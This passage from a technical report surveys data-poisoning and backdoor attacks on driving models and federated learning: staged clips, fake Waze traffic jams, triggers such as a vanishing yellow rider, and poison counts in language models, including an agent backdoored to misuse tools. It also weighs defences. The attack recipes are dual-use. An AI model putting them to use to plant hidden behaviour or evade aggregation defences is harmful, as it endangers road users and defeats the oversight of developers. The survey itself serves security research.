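The effect of the 200 staged clips depends on the rest of the training data. In a collection of a million clips of all kinds, they make up only 0.02%. But most of the million don't involve tyres, so they may do little to correct what the model learns about tyres. If the older collection has 18,000 honest clips of tyres, the staged share of tyre scenes drops to 1%. Experiments on backdoors can test how small a share is enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

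Data leakage can hide this attack too, because the uploads in Karpathy's design supply both the training and the validation data. With a random split, a model that drives over tyres is scored as correct in about one tyre test in ten. A validation set collected before the filter was deployed would avoid this.

Some uploaded clips may also count for more than others. Electrek (2024) describes a Business Insider report that Tesla gave special attention to data from Elon Musk's cars and from well-known drivers who post videos of the software. Business Insider based the report on interviews with more than a dozen current and former workers, nearly all anonymous. If the report is right, an attacker might gain more from one scene on those drivers' usual routes than from many scenes elsewhere.

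### False crowds in navigation services

Navigation apps have accepted data from strangers for much longer, and people have fooled them in public. In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert showed a video in which he pulled a handcart of phones through Berlin and Google Maps displayed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. The cart held 99 phones, each with its own SIM card, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Google told 9to5Google, after some people doubted the video, that it does treat many devices in one place as proof of a jam. Android Authority reported that others later repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones.

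*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested whether simulated cars, which existed only as software, could create false traffic jams on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. The researchers chose remote roads in the early morning hours and stopped if a real user came near. On roads in several US states and Canada, a single slow simulated car always produced a jam on the map when no real users were present.

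With real users on the road, the fake cars had to outvote them. The researchers worked out from their tests that Waze did not use a simple average of the reported speeds. It gave extra weight to the larger group:

estimated speed = (v_large × n_large + v_average × n_small) / (n_large + n_small)

Here n_large and n_small are the numbers of cars in the two groups, v_large is the speed of the larger group, and v_average is the average speed of all the cars. If three fake cars report 10 mph and two real ones report 30 mph, the simple average is 18 mph, but the formula gives 13.2 mph. This rule makes sense when most users are honest, since it reduces the influence of the occasional driver who stops for coffee. When most of the cars are fake, it reduces the influence of the real ones. In the largest test, one server simulated 1,000 cars and kept a jam on the map for an hour.

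Fleet learning should be harder to fool than a traffic app like Waze. A phone reports little more than position and speed, while a car sends video that somebody may look at, and the maker tests a retrained model before it reaches customers. But what a driving model learns from false data stays in it until the maker finds the error and retrains, whereas a false jam on Waze disappeared within about half an hour once the fake cars stopped reporting.

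The defence that Wang and colleagues proposed could be useful for cars too. Phones that pass each other confirm the meeting by short-range radio, which worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres in a motorway test. Simulated phones can't meet real ones, so they form a separate cluster with few links to other phones. A carmaker could give more weight to a clip when a second, unrelated car had recorded the same scene. This would catch a modified car that reports a nonexistent tyre, but not a foam tyre that really is on the road. It would also work worst for brief, rare events, which often only one car records. Discarding every report that others contradict is risky too. Wang and colleagues warned that attackers could shut down the service by sending contradictions, and the same attack on a fleet might get genuine clips discarded.

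So far, the evidence of poisoning in driving models comes from experiments. Wang, Wang and Ban write in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* that such attacks have already taken place in practice, but they use "poisoning" to include false data sent to a finished system. Their introductory examples include false satellite signals, replayed lidar data and lights that blind cameras, which this report classes as evasion or sensor attacks. Their example from training is a study in which researchers fed manipulated traffic signs into a vision system's dataset. None of these is a confirmed poisoning of a model in customers' cars. A real case could be hard to recognise, because the maker would have to trace a driving error to particular clips and then show that someone had planted them.

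## Can poisoned driving data plant a hidden behaviour?

If a car has learned to drive over tyres, someone may notice the first time it encounters a real one. A backdoor is harder to notice because the car misbehaves only when the attacker's trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that detect lanes, recognise objects in lidar data, predict traffic and drive simulated cars. In each of these experiments, a single developer trained the model on centrally collected data, much as Tesla does with its customers' clips.

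### One model, two lessons

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, write the attacker's goal as a sum of two losses. A loss is the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified form, the attacker wants a model f that solves

minimise Σ_clean L(f(x), y) + λ Σ_triggered L(f(x + trigger), y*)

The first sum covers ordinary scenes x with their correct answers y. The second covers scenes that contain the trigger and penalises any answer except y*, the one the attacker has chosen. The number λ sets the weight of the second sum.

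An attacker who only supplies data can't rewrite the developer's training program, but doesn't need to. The developer minimises the average loss over all the examples, and if a share p of them is poisoned, that average is already

(1 − p) × clean loss + p × triggered loss

A large network can usually make both parts small at once, because the trigger shows it which kind of example it is dealing with.

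The same arithmetic explains why test scores barely change. If a share q of the test scenes contains the trigger, then

test score = (1 − q) × score without trigger + q × score with trigger

If the trigger appears in one test scene in a million and the model gets every such scene wrong, the model's overall accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points. An attacker who picks an odd enough trigger can expect it to appear in none of the test scenes. Test drives on public roads can miss the hidden behaviour for the same reason.

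Wang and colleagues attacked DriveVLM, a model that looks at camera images and answers written questions about driving. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question translated from English into another language. With 2.5% to 10% of the data poisoned, the larger version of the model gave the attacker's answer in 90% of triggered cases on average and never without the trigger. Most of its scores on ordinary questions even improved. The attack aimed to produce a wrong text answer, and nobody measured how that answer would affect a car's driving. A roadside attacker could paint the graffiti but would have no obvious way to change the language of the questions that the car's software sends to the model.

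### A rider who vanishes

An attacker can influence the steering more directly through a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks an open-source system in which a world model predicts the next few video frames and a second network plans a path using the world model's internal representation of that future.

The researchers used eight-frame windows from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with 28,130 for training and 6,019 for validation. The model receives the first four frames and learns to predict the last four. To poison a window, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. A model trained on these windows learns to predict that yellow riders will disappear and leave the road clear. The researchers did not alter the path planner's training data.

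They then showed the system new scenes with the rider in all four input frames. They counted a path as unsafe if it kept going forward when the right response was to slow down or stop.

| World model | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

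The clean model also failed fairly often, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 74 of the 86 percentage points in the bottom row. On scenes without the rider, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both the realism of their predictions and the accuracy of the planned path.

Shuai and colleagues list 1,707 poisoned windows in each pass through the data, which is 5% of the training and validation windows together. Of the training windows alone, 5% would be about 1,400, so 1,707 is about 6%. The poisoned windows overlap and all come from 1,500 edited frames. If each insertion lasted four frames, as in the paper's example, the attacker had to fake about 375 short appearances of the rider.

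The test set was probably small. The paper lists 28 windows for validating the attack, but no whole number out of 28 gives 86.2%, so the number of trials is unclear. The threshold for an unsafe path was also low enough that a car creeping forward slightly could count. The test was open-loop, meaning no car drove the planned path, so no collision could occur. It covered one system, one front camera and one trigger, which the researchers edited into the images. The trigger also wasn't very specific. A rider in blue set off the full failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so ordinary traffic might expose the backdoor.

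This attack would also be hard to stage on a real street, because real riders don't vanish between two frames. The attacker would need to edit recordings, so the likely sources are a modified car, a dataset's publisher or an intruder in the maker's servers. A program that follows objects through a clip, as Motional's offline labelling system does, could detect the edit by flagging a rider who disappears from an open road.

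### Other cars as the trigger

A trigger can also be a movement. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the paths of two other cars as the trigger. In the simplest version, both cars pass the victim at the same moment, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left. The attackers don't have to leave a suspicious object by the road, and their cars can drive normally.

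The researchers described each manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "car A enters this area between second 3 and second 5". Software generated many paths, scored how well each fitted the description, and adjusted the starting positions and speeds until it found paths that matched. The researchers then added these drives to the training data, replacing the victim's correct action with the sudden turn and changing its reward to match. Poisoned drives made up 10% of the data.

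At first the backdoor was too easy to set off, because one passing car looked so much like two that the victim often turned anyway. The researchers added an equal number of decoys, which were drives that resembled the trigger but in which the victim behaved correctly. On the medium and hard maps, the decoys cut the rate of failed trips after a near-trigger from 78–100% to 9–13%.

The tests ran in the MetaDrive simulator, with 100 trips per setting, and measured how often the car failed to reach its destination. This is a system-level result, unlike BadDreamer's. On the easy map, the poisoned agent completed every trip without the trigger and none with it. On the hard map, it failed 33% of trips without the trigger and 100% with it. A clean agent failed 18% of trips on the hard map, so a developer who had one for comparison might have noticed the poisoned agent's higher failure rate. More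 complicated triggers worked less well. When the trigger required one car to brake sharply while the other overtook, the failure rate on the hard map was 56%.

Those figures come from an agent that learned from recorded rewards. The attack was weaker against behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. On the hard map, the cloned agent failed 35% of trips without the trigger and 31% with it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on trip completion there, though it did work on the easier maps. This matters because end-to-end models are usually trained first to imitate human drivers. But behaviour cloning produced the worst driving in the study, and a better imitator might have learned the backdoor too.

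The simulated cars received numbers describing their own motion and the surrounding traffic rather than camera images. Two passing cars are much easier to recognise in such data than on video. The attacker also needed to rewrite actions and rewards, so two accomplices could not have planted this backdoor just by being filmed as they drove past Teslas. Chen and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a dishonest labelling company, and note that the makers of nuScenes and other public datasets hired outside firms for labelling.

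### Poison that passes through a generator

Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding altered or synthetic examples, a practice called data augmentation. Some earlier work on images suggested that this weakens poisoning, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, July 2026) reported the opposite for three-dimensional point clouds, the kind of data that lidar produces.

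The experiment used computer-designed objects of two classes, with 1,500 training shapes and 300 test shapes in each. One class was poisoned by randomly deleting half of the points from up to 40% of its training shapes. One classifier trained directly on the resulting collection. Another trained on the same number of shapes produced by a generative adversarial network, a program that had learned from the same poisoned collection to produce new shapes.

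At 10% poisoning, the attack caused the first classifier to miss an extra 1.2% of the test objects and the second an extra 6.4%. At 40% poisoning, the extra misses rose to 5.8% and 17.6%. These are percentages of all 600 test objects, although only half belonged to the attacked class. The 17.6% therefore means about 106 extra misses among the 300 objects in that class, or more than a third.

The experiment had no trigger, so the damage appeared in ordinary testing. The result therefore concerns general poisoning, with backdoors only as a possible extension. Lazrag and colleagues explain the damage by suggesting that augmentation multiplies the poisoned samples. This is plausible, but they measured only worse classification and did not report how many of the generated shapes were defective. Clean, complete design models are also very different from lidar scans of a street, and few attackers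 will control 40% of a class.

The question will matter more as carmakers train on generated scenes. Even simple augmentation can help an attacker by increasing the number of poisoned clips. Suppose a carmaker has 250 poisoned clips in a million and turns each clip into four versions. The poisoned share is still 0.025%, but there are now 1,000 poisoned clips. This helps the attacker only if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

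### Is 5% out of reach?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that nobody could poison 5% of a large fleet's data. Five per cent of a million clips is 50,000, and the attacker with the foam tyres poisoned only 200. If a backdoor requires poisoning a fixed share of the data, collecting more data makes a carmaker safer.

Experiments on language models have undermined this argument, at least for text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the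 smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or pieces of words, out of 260 billion for the largest model:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

In fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, the success of a different backdoor also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

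There is good reason to expect something similar in driving, because each poisoned example trains the model towards the hidden behaviour, and clean examples counteract this only if they contain something like the trigger.

But 250 examples are not always enough. Souly and colleagues tested simple language backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that it may. It reports 161 training runs intended to make a language-model agent misuse its software tools when it met a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

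Driving video differs from text in ways that could raise the number further. A trigger phrase is the same every time, whereas a rider's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. Frames from one clip are also nearly identical, so 1,000 poisoned windows from 50 encounters probably teach the model less than 1,000 separate encounters would. A large fleet also records many real delivery riders in yellow, none of whom vanish. These clips counteract the poisoned ones, and their number grows with the fleet. An attacker would want a trigger that honest drivers rarely film, but an upload filter for unusual scenes may then select it, as with the foam tyres.

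The best evidence from vision is in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). They trained models to match images with captions, after pasting a small checkerboard patch on some images and giving those images captions for the wrong kind of object. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it was strong up to about a million images and then weakened. A constant number of poisoned images can therefore work in vision too, if it is large enough, although a patch in a fixed corner is a much simpler trigger than anything in traffic.

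Most other experiments vary the poisoned share of a single dataset. The number of poisoned examples rises with the share, so these experiments can't show which of the two matters, but they do show that attacks can succeed with less than 5%. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for an object detector, and the attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the data was poisoned. *RPP* (2026) reports more than 95% success with 0.3% poisoning in very unbalanced datasets, where some classes have far fewer examples than others. Driving data are unbalanced in this way. However, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found several image triggers that did poorly at 1% and worked reliably only at about 5%.

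*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) poisoned the fewest frames of any driving experiment. It added a computer-optimised ball of 250 points to a car in 16 of 3,260 lidar frames, or 0.5%. Every label stayed correct, so a reviewer comparing labels with objects would find no error. After training on these frames, the detector reported a car in 73% of cases when the same ball was placed on a pedestrian or cyclist. When a random ball of points was planted in the same way, the rate was 42%.

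Sixteen frames is alarmingly few, but the result has weaknesses. The detector's average precision on clean data fell by 6.1 points, which a developer would probably investigate. A second detector needed 10% poisoning, and on that detector the optimised ball did worse than the random one at the main setting. Parsons and Li trained each model only once. They also added the points by software, so nobody knows yet whether a physical object would produce the same effect.

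*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) attacked robotics models that turn images and instructions into movements. With 1% of the data poisoned, the robot carried out the attacker's task 78.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. But the attacker also adjusts how the model learns from the poisoned examples during training, which a supplier of pre-trained models could do but a car's owner could not.

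The objection holds if an outsider must poison a fixed share of everything a fleet records. It is much weaker when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small, selected dataset, as in BadDreamer, where about 375 fake appearances were enough. For large collections, based on the language and image results, I think an attacker is more likely to need hundreds or a few thousand clips than a fixed percentage of the data.

 

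A direct test would keep the number of poisoned clips fixed while increasing the number of clean ones, but none of these driving experiments did that.

### Finding the poison or removing its effect

Provenance records list where each clip came from and who has edited or labelled it since. They work only if the attacker can't falsify them, and keeping them is awkward for a maker that promises not to link clips to cars. They should help most against edited data. A maker that kept signed originals could compare them with the training files and find a rider added later, or a steering command that a labelling firm had changed. If the maker discovers one poisoned clip, the records also let it remove everything else from the same source and retrain. They wouldn't reveal an attack that used a physical object on a real car, because the record of that clip would be accurate. The case for provenance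 records rests on reasoning, since none of the driving experiments tested them.

Outlier filtering relies on poisoned examples looking or behaving differently from clean ones. It can work well on small photographs. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), 50 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave the attack a success rate of 91.8%, and an outlier filter cut that to 18.7%.

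Detection results on driving models are worse. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add patches of mud or traffic cones to 10% of the training images, and labelled those images with false lane positions. Three detectors of manipulated images each caught fewer than 3% of the muddy ones. A general vision-language model, prompted to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned images, caught 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Mud and cones are normal on roads, so the images contained little that looked anomalous.

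Chen and colleagues tried two related defences against their passing-car attack. Smoothing the recorded paths before training cut failed trips from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the victim brake, but didn't change the failure rate when it made the victim turn left. The other defence limits how far any single example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. It left the failure rate at 100%, probably because the poisoned drives didn't cause unusually large changes.

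A stricter filter would also discard many of the rare scenes that a carmaker wants from its fleet. *RPP* offers a mathematical guarantee that its filter will detect poisoned samples, but only if the trigger changes the input by more than a certain amount. It is unclear how to measure that change for a staged scene, which has no clean original for comparison.

Trigger reconstruction examines the finished model instead of the data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) explains that the defender searches for a possible trigger and can then train the model to ignore it. For an image classifier, the classic version searches for a small change to the input, as an evasion attack does, but the same change must produce the same wrong answer on many different images. If an unusually small change works for one answer, the model probably has a backdoor. In the 2023 experiment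 with 50 poisoned photographs, this defence cut the attack's success rate to 23.7%. A carmaker can also use it to check a model bought from a supplier, whose training data the carmaker may never see.

The search is designed for a compact trigger pattern and a short list of answers to try. Two cars passing at once cannot be added to a single image as a pattern, and a planned path can go wrong in countless ways. Chen and colleagues considered existing defences of this type unsuitable for their attack and did not test them. BadDreamer's experiments included no defences. It is therefore unknown whether reconstruction can find a trigger made of movement.

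Fine-tuning on trusted data relies on the developer having a clean dataset and on further training overwriting the backdoor. But clean scenes rarely contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to change the model's response to it. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes. The success rate of the attack, which shifted the detected lanes sideways, fell only from 74.19% to 63.68%. This rate is a share of lane points, so it measures model error, not where a car would have driven. In language models, Souly and colleagues found that thousands of further steps on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

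Pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor, did no better for lane detection. When Liao and colleagues removed 50 of the 512 units in one layer, the attack's success rate barely changed. Removing 400 cut that rate to 15.87%, but also cut the detector's accuracy on clean images from 74.20% to 21.19%, making it useless for driving.

Repairs designed for classifiers also transfer badly to object detectors. A detector makes many predictions for each image, and those for other objects dilute the correction for the attacked one, according to *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026). The paper's method creates difficult images that imitate the effects of a backdoor, and concentrates the repair on predictions for the targeted object. The defender doesn't have to know whether the attacker wants objects to disappear or change class.

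Fine-tuning should work much better once the developer knows the trigger and can add correct examples that contain it, such as yellow riders who stay on the road. The decoys in the passing-cars experiment show that a model can learn such fine distinctions. Until the developer knows the trigger, they depend on inspecting the data and the model, but in federated learning the server has no clips to inspect.

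## Can vehicles that train a model together keep out a malicious member?

In federated learning, cars send model updates, which are long lists of proposed changes to the numbers inside the shared model. Sending updates instead of video saves the manufacturer the cost of transferring and storing the video, and gives customers more privacy. It also helps a malicious car, which can make up an update without having any video.

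It is unclear whether any carmaker uses federated learning in customers' cars. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) says that companies such as Toyota and Ford were exploring it for tasks such as object detection and turn-signal prediction. The production systems listed in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) come from phones and banking. Google used federated learning to predict the next word on its keyboard, Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank used it to predict credit risk. Tesla, Waymo and Motional describe collecting recordings on central servers instead. Carmakers don't publish everything about their training, so some may use federated learning without saying so. The experiments below all simulate the federation on ordinary computers.

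### How the server combines the updates

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model, w, to a randomly chosen group of K cars. Each car trains its copy on its own recordings and returns the difference, Δ, between the new copy and the old one. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server then computes

w_new = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + p_KΔ_K

Here p₁ is the first car's share of the group's training examples, p₂ is the second car's, and so on. A car with 600 images therefore has ten times the influence of a car with 60. A car could gain influence by overstating its number of images, so *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, gives every member equal weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each member may contribute also works well against poisoned data.

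Equal weights still leave plain averaging open to a crude attack called model replacement. Suppose the attacker wants the shared model to become w*, and training is nearly finished, so the honest updates are close to zero. With ten cars in the group, the attacker's car sends 10(w* − w). The server takes a tenth of that and gets

w + (1/10) × 10(w* − w) = w*

To replace the whole model, a single car must send an unusually large update, so the server can stop the attack by limiting the size of updates, a defence called norm bounding. If an update's length ‖Δ‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖Δ‖, which shrinks it to length τ.

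### Rules that ignore outliers

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation whose result a few extreme updates can't change much. For example, suppose five cars each propose a change to a single number in the model. Four are honest and propose 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The fifth is malicious and proposes 50.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
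| Plain average | Adds all five and divides by five | 10.8 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the other three | 1.1 |
| Krum | Keeps only the proposal closest to its neighbours | 0.9 |

Krum adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. With n updates and m expected attackers, it counts n − m − 2 neighbours, which is two in this example. Krum keeps the proposal of 0.9, which is 0.1 and 0.2 away from its two nearest neighbours and so has the lowest total, 0.3. Real updates contain millions of numbers, and Krum measures distance across all of them. It keeps or rejects each update as a whole, while trimmed mean treats each number separately. A variant, Multi-Krum, keeps several updates and averages them.

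Trimming limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If the malicious car had proposed 1.4 instead of 50, the trimmed mean would still have been 1.1, so the attacker can get the same result while looking like an honest car. An error of 0.1 in one number is small, but the attacker can push every number in a chosen direction each time the server picks the car.

The server can also check the updates against data it trusts. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to cars whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Other methods test the cars' models on the trusted data and drop the cars whose models seem harmful. Dao and colleagues, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *FAROS*, object that federated learning is supposed to work without a central store of clean data. This objection seems weaker for carmakers, which can collect clean data with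 their own test cars. A bigger problem is that a test on clean data may not reveal a backdoor.

### Four malicious cars out of forty

Garg and colleagues tested these defences on a driving task. Their model predicts the car's path, as 17 points in space, from one camera image. The data came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in 14 European countries. The researchers simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and the server picked ten cars at random in each of 30 rounds. They split 72,000 training images at random among the cars, which gave each car 60 new images per round.

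Their first attack, FLStealth, tries to ruin the model. A malicious car trains an honest copy, to learn what an honest update would look like, and then a harmful copy that minimises

−κ × (error of the predicted path) + (distance from the honest copy)

The minus sign favors large errors, and the distance term keeps the harmful copy similar to an honest one. The constant κ, here one billionth, balances these two goals.

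The second, the Off-Track Attack, plants a backdoor. The malicious cars add a red square to 30% of their images and change the path labelled as correct for those images so that it turns right at the end. When they altered a much larger share of their images, the defences identified them easily, and when they altered a much smaller share, the model didn't learn to respond to the square.

The table gives the average path error on test images over the last ten rounds. The final column shows how much the backdoored model's error rose when the researchers added the red square to the test images.

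| Defence | No attack | FLStealth | Off-Track: extra error with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 342 billion | 0.33 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 | Not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million | Not tested |
| PCA Defence (looks for outliers among compressed updates) | 3.26 | 2.2 billion | 0.21 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 0.39 |
| LFR (drops cars that worsen the combined model) | 3.06 | 42.5 | 0.39 |
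| Loss Defence (drops cars whose own models do badly) | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.19 |
| LossFusion (runs the last two and keeps the better model) | 2.99 | 3.09 | 0.20 |

For LFR, the paper prints an extra error of 0.33, but the two errors it lists, 2.92 and 3.31, differ by 0.39.

FLStealth got past most of the rules that compare updates with each other, as it was designed to, but failed against Loss Defence, which measures what the attack makes worse. LFR failed when two attackers' updates partly cancelled out. Removing either one made the model worse, so LFR kept both and threw out four other cars. The enormous errors are averages over ten training runs, and a single ruined run could produce them, so they don't show how often a defence failed. They also make FLStealth less dangerous on the road than it looks, because a developer who tests a model and finds an error in the millions won't release it.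 The attack could waste a training run, but an earlier copy of the model would still work.

A backdoor is more worrying because the model still passes ordinary tests. Garg and colleagues conclude that Off-Track evaded every defence they tried it against, but their results only weakly support this. The trigger, a red square, raised the error by 0.06 to 0.39 from a base of about 3, or roughly 2% to 13%. They also don't report how a clean model performs on images with the square, so some of the increase may come from the square covering part of the scene.

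On the other hand, average error is a poor way to detect this backdoor. The attack moves only the last five of the 17 points, and the other 12 dilute the effect. If all the extra error under FLTrust fell on those five points, each would be off by a further

0.39 × 17 / 5 ≈ 1.3

The average barely moved under Multi-Krum, but when the researchers looked at individual predictions, the paths still followed the attacker's turn. The backdoor may well have survived every defence. The paper doesn't report the share of paths that turned right, which would have shown whether it did.

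It is also unclear what a car would do. Given the paper's spacing, the five altered points all lie more than 80 metres ahead, assuming the distances are in metres. A car that plans a new path several times a second drives only the nearest part of each one, so it might pass the trigger before it reached the turn. The most realistic test used a photograph of a road in Singapore where a person held up a computer screen showing the pattern. The predicted path went right instead of left, but no car drove it.

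### The luck of the draw

Random sampling creates a risk of its own, because a defence built for two attackers may face three. With four malicious cars among 40 and ten places in each round, the chance of drawing exactly k attackers is

P(k) = C(4, k) × C(36, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b cars from a. This gives the following chances for each round:

| Malicious cars drawn | Chance |
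|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

At least one attacker takes part in 70% of rounds. The trimmed mean in this experiment dropped two cars from each end, so three or four attackers were more than it allowed for. That happens in about 4.2% of rounds, which sounds tolerable, but training lasts 30 rounds:

1 − (1 − 0.042)³⁰ ≈ 0.72

Nearly three in four training runs will include at least one such round. One may be enough to plant a backdoor, since Garg and colleagues point out that an attack that gets through once reaches every car with the next version of the model. Later honest updates may weaken it. The setup also didn't meet Krum's condition, which *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as 2m + 2 < n. With m set to four and ten cars in the round, 2m + 2 is exactly ten.

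A carmaker can easily reduce this risk by drawing a larger group of cars each round. If 40 of the 400 cars in a federation were malicious and the server drew 100 per round, the chance of attackers making up more than a fifth of the group would be less than one in a thousand.

### Honest cars that look like attackers

Garg and colleagues admit that their random split of the images is unrealistic. It gave every car a similar mix of roads and weather. A real car in northern Sweden may see snow for months while one in Sicily sees none. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, explain that such differences, together with small local datasets, push the cars' updates in different directions.

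Suppose the car proposing 1.4 in the earlier example is the only one that drives in snow. Krum discards its proposal. The trimmed mean keeps the 1.4 when the malicious car proposes 50, because 50 is then the highest number, but drops it when all the cars are honest. Either rule may discard the experience of snow that the carmaker wanted from its fleet.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how this affects average accuracy when there is no attacker, using small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 members. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and trimmed mean matched plain averaging, so Krum's large loss came from keeping only one update. But a model can lose a rare skill, such as driving in snow, with little change in its average accuracy, just as it can contain a backdoor.

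Detectors that try to identify the attackers can do even worse. Dao and colleagues tested FLAME, which groups updates by direction and rejects those outside the main group. Against a simple backdoor, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it rejected were honest. Hu and colleagues blame part of this problem on fixed settings. A detector sensitive enough to catch a subtle attack will also reject honest members with unusual data. Their method, FAROS, measures how widely the updates spread in each round and becomes less sensitive when the spread is large. That should protect the car in the snow, but the attackers' updates count towards the spread too, so attackers might be able to lower the detector's sensitivity deliberately.

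In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, splitting the images randomly probably helped both the defence and the attackers. It made honest updates more alike than they would be in a real fleet, which should make an attacker easier to spot. But it also made the attackers' own images typical, so the copies of the model they trained honestly were a good guide to what everyone else would send.

A backdoor can succeed even when members train on different mixes of data. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, gave each of eight members a different mix of German traffic signs and made two of them malicious. The trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, and the attack succeeded when the model classified the sign as one chosen priority sign. The malicious members trained on pairs of images with and without the cap, and a penalty kept their updates close to the shared model.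 The attack succeeded in 99.4% of cases against trimmed mean and 98.4% against Multi-Krum. A simpler attack, without the penalty and the other refinements, succeeded in 63.4% of cases against Multi-Krum. These results measure only model errors on edited pictures. A quarter of the members were also malicious and took part in every round, which is far more than an attacker could expect in a large fleet.

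### Updates the server isn't supposed to see

Keeping the recordings in the car doesn't keep everything in them private, because an update depends on the data behind it. The simplest case shows how. Let a model with a single layer predict wx + b from one example x, and let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. Training changes each weight in proportion to gx and changes b in proportion to g. Anyone who sees both changes can compute

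(change in w) / (change in b) = gx / g = x

and has the original example. A real update mixes many images in a deep network over several passes, which makes exact recovery much harder. But an attacker may not need the picture. It could be enough to learn that a particular clip was in the training data, or that the car often passes a certain clinic. Garg and colleagues assume a server that follows the rules but may be curious about what it receives, and don't test what such a server could learn about a driver. For driving models, then, their experiment leaves the size of the privacy risk unknown.

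Secure aggregation hides individual updates and lets the server see only their total. Suppose two cars want to send 0.9 and 1.4. They agree on a random number, say 37. One sends 0.9 + 37 = 37.9 and the other sends 1.4 − 37 = −35.6. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to 2.3, the correct total. In a larger group, each car does this with several others. The system also needs a way to recover when a car drops out before the random numbers cancel. Short or unreliable radio contact makes such dropouts more likely.

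Secure aggregation hides each car's update from the server, which protects drivers' privacy but also helps attackers avoid detection. Krum, trimmed mean and most detectors require access to individual updates, and the tests by Dao and colleagues assume that the server has it. Two approaches partly resolve this conflict. Fenaux and colleagues note that norm bounding works with secure aggregation, because a car can prove cryptographically that its update's norm is within the limit without revealing the update. Multiparty computation goes further by letting several parties run a defence on data that none of them can read. Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, ran FLTrust this way, but the model took longer to reach good accuracy.

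Many federated systems may have neither protection. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industry platforms, of which four support secure aggregation and only two include a rule such as Krum. The list covers general-purpose software and doesn't show how a particular carmaker would set it up.

### How many members could an attacker control?

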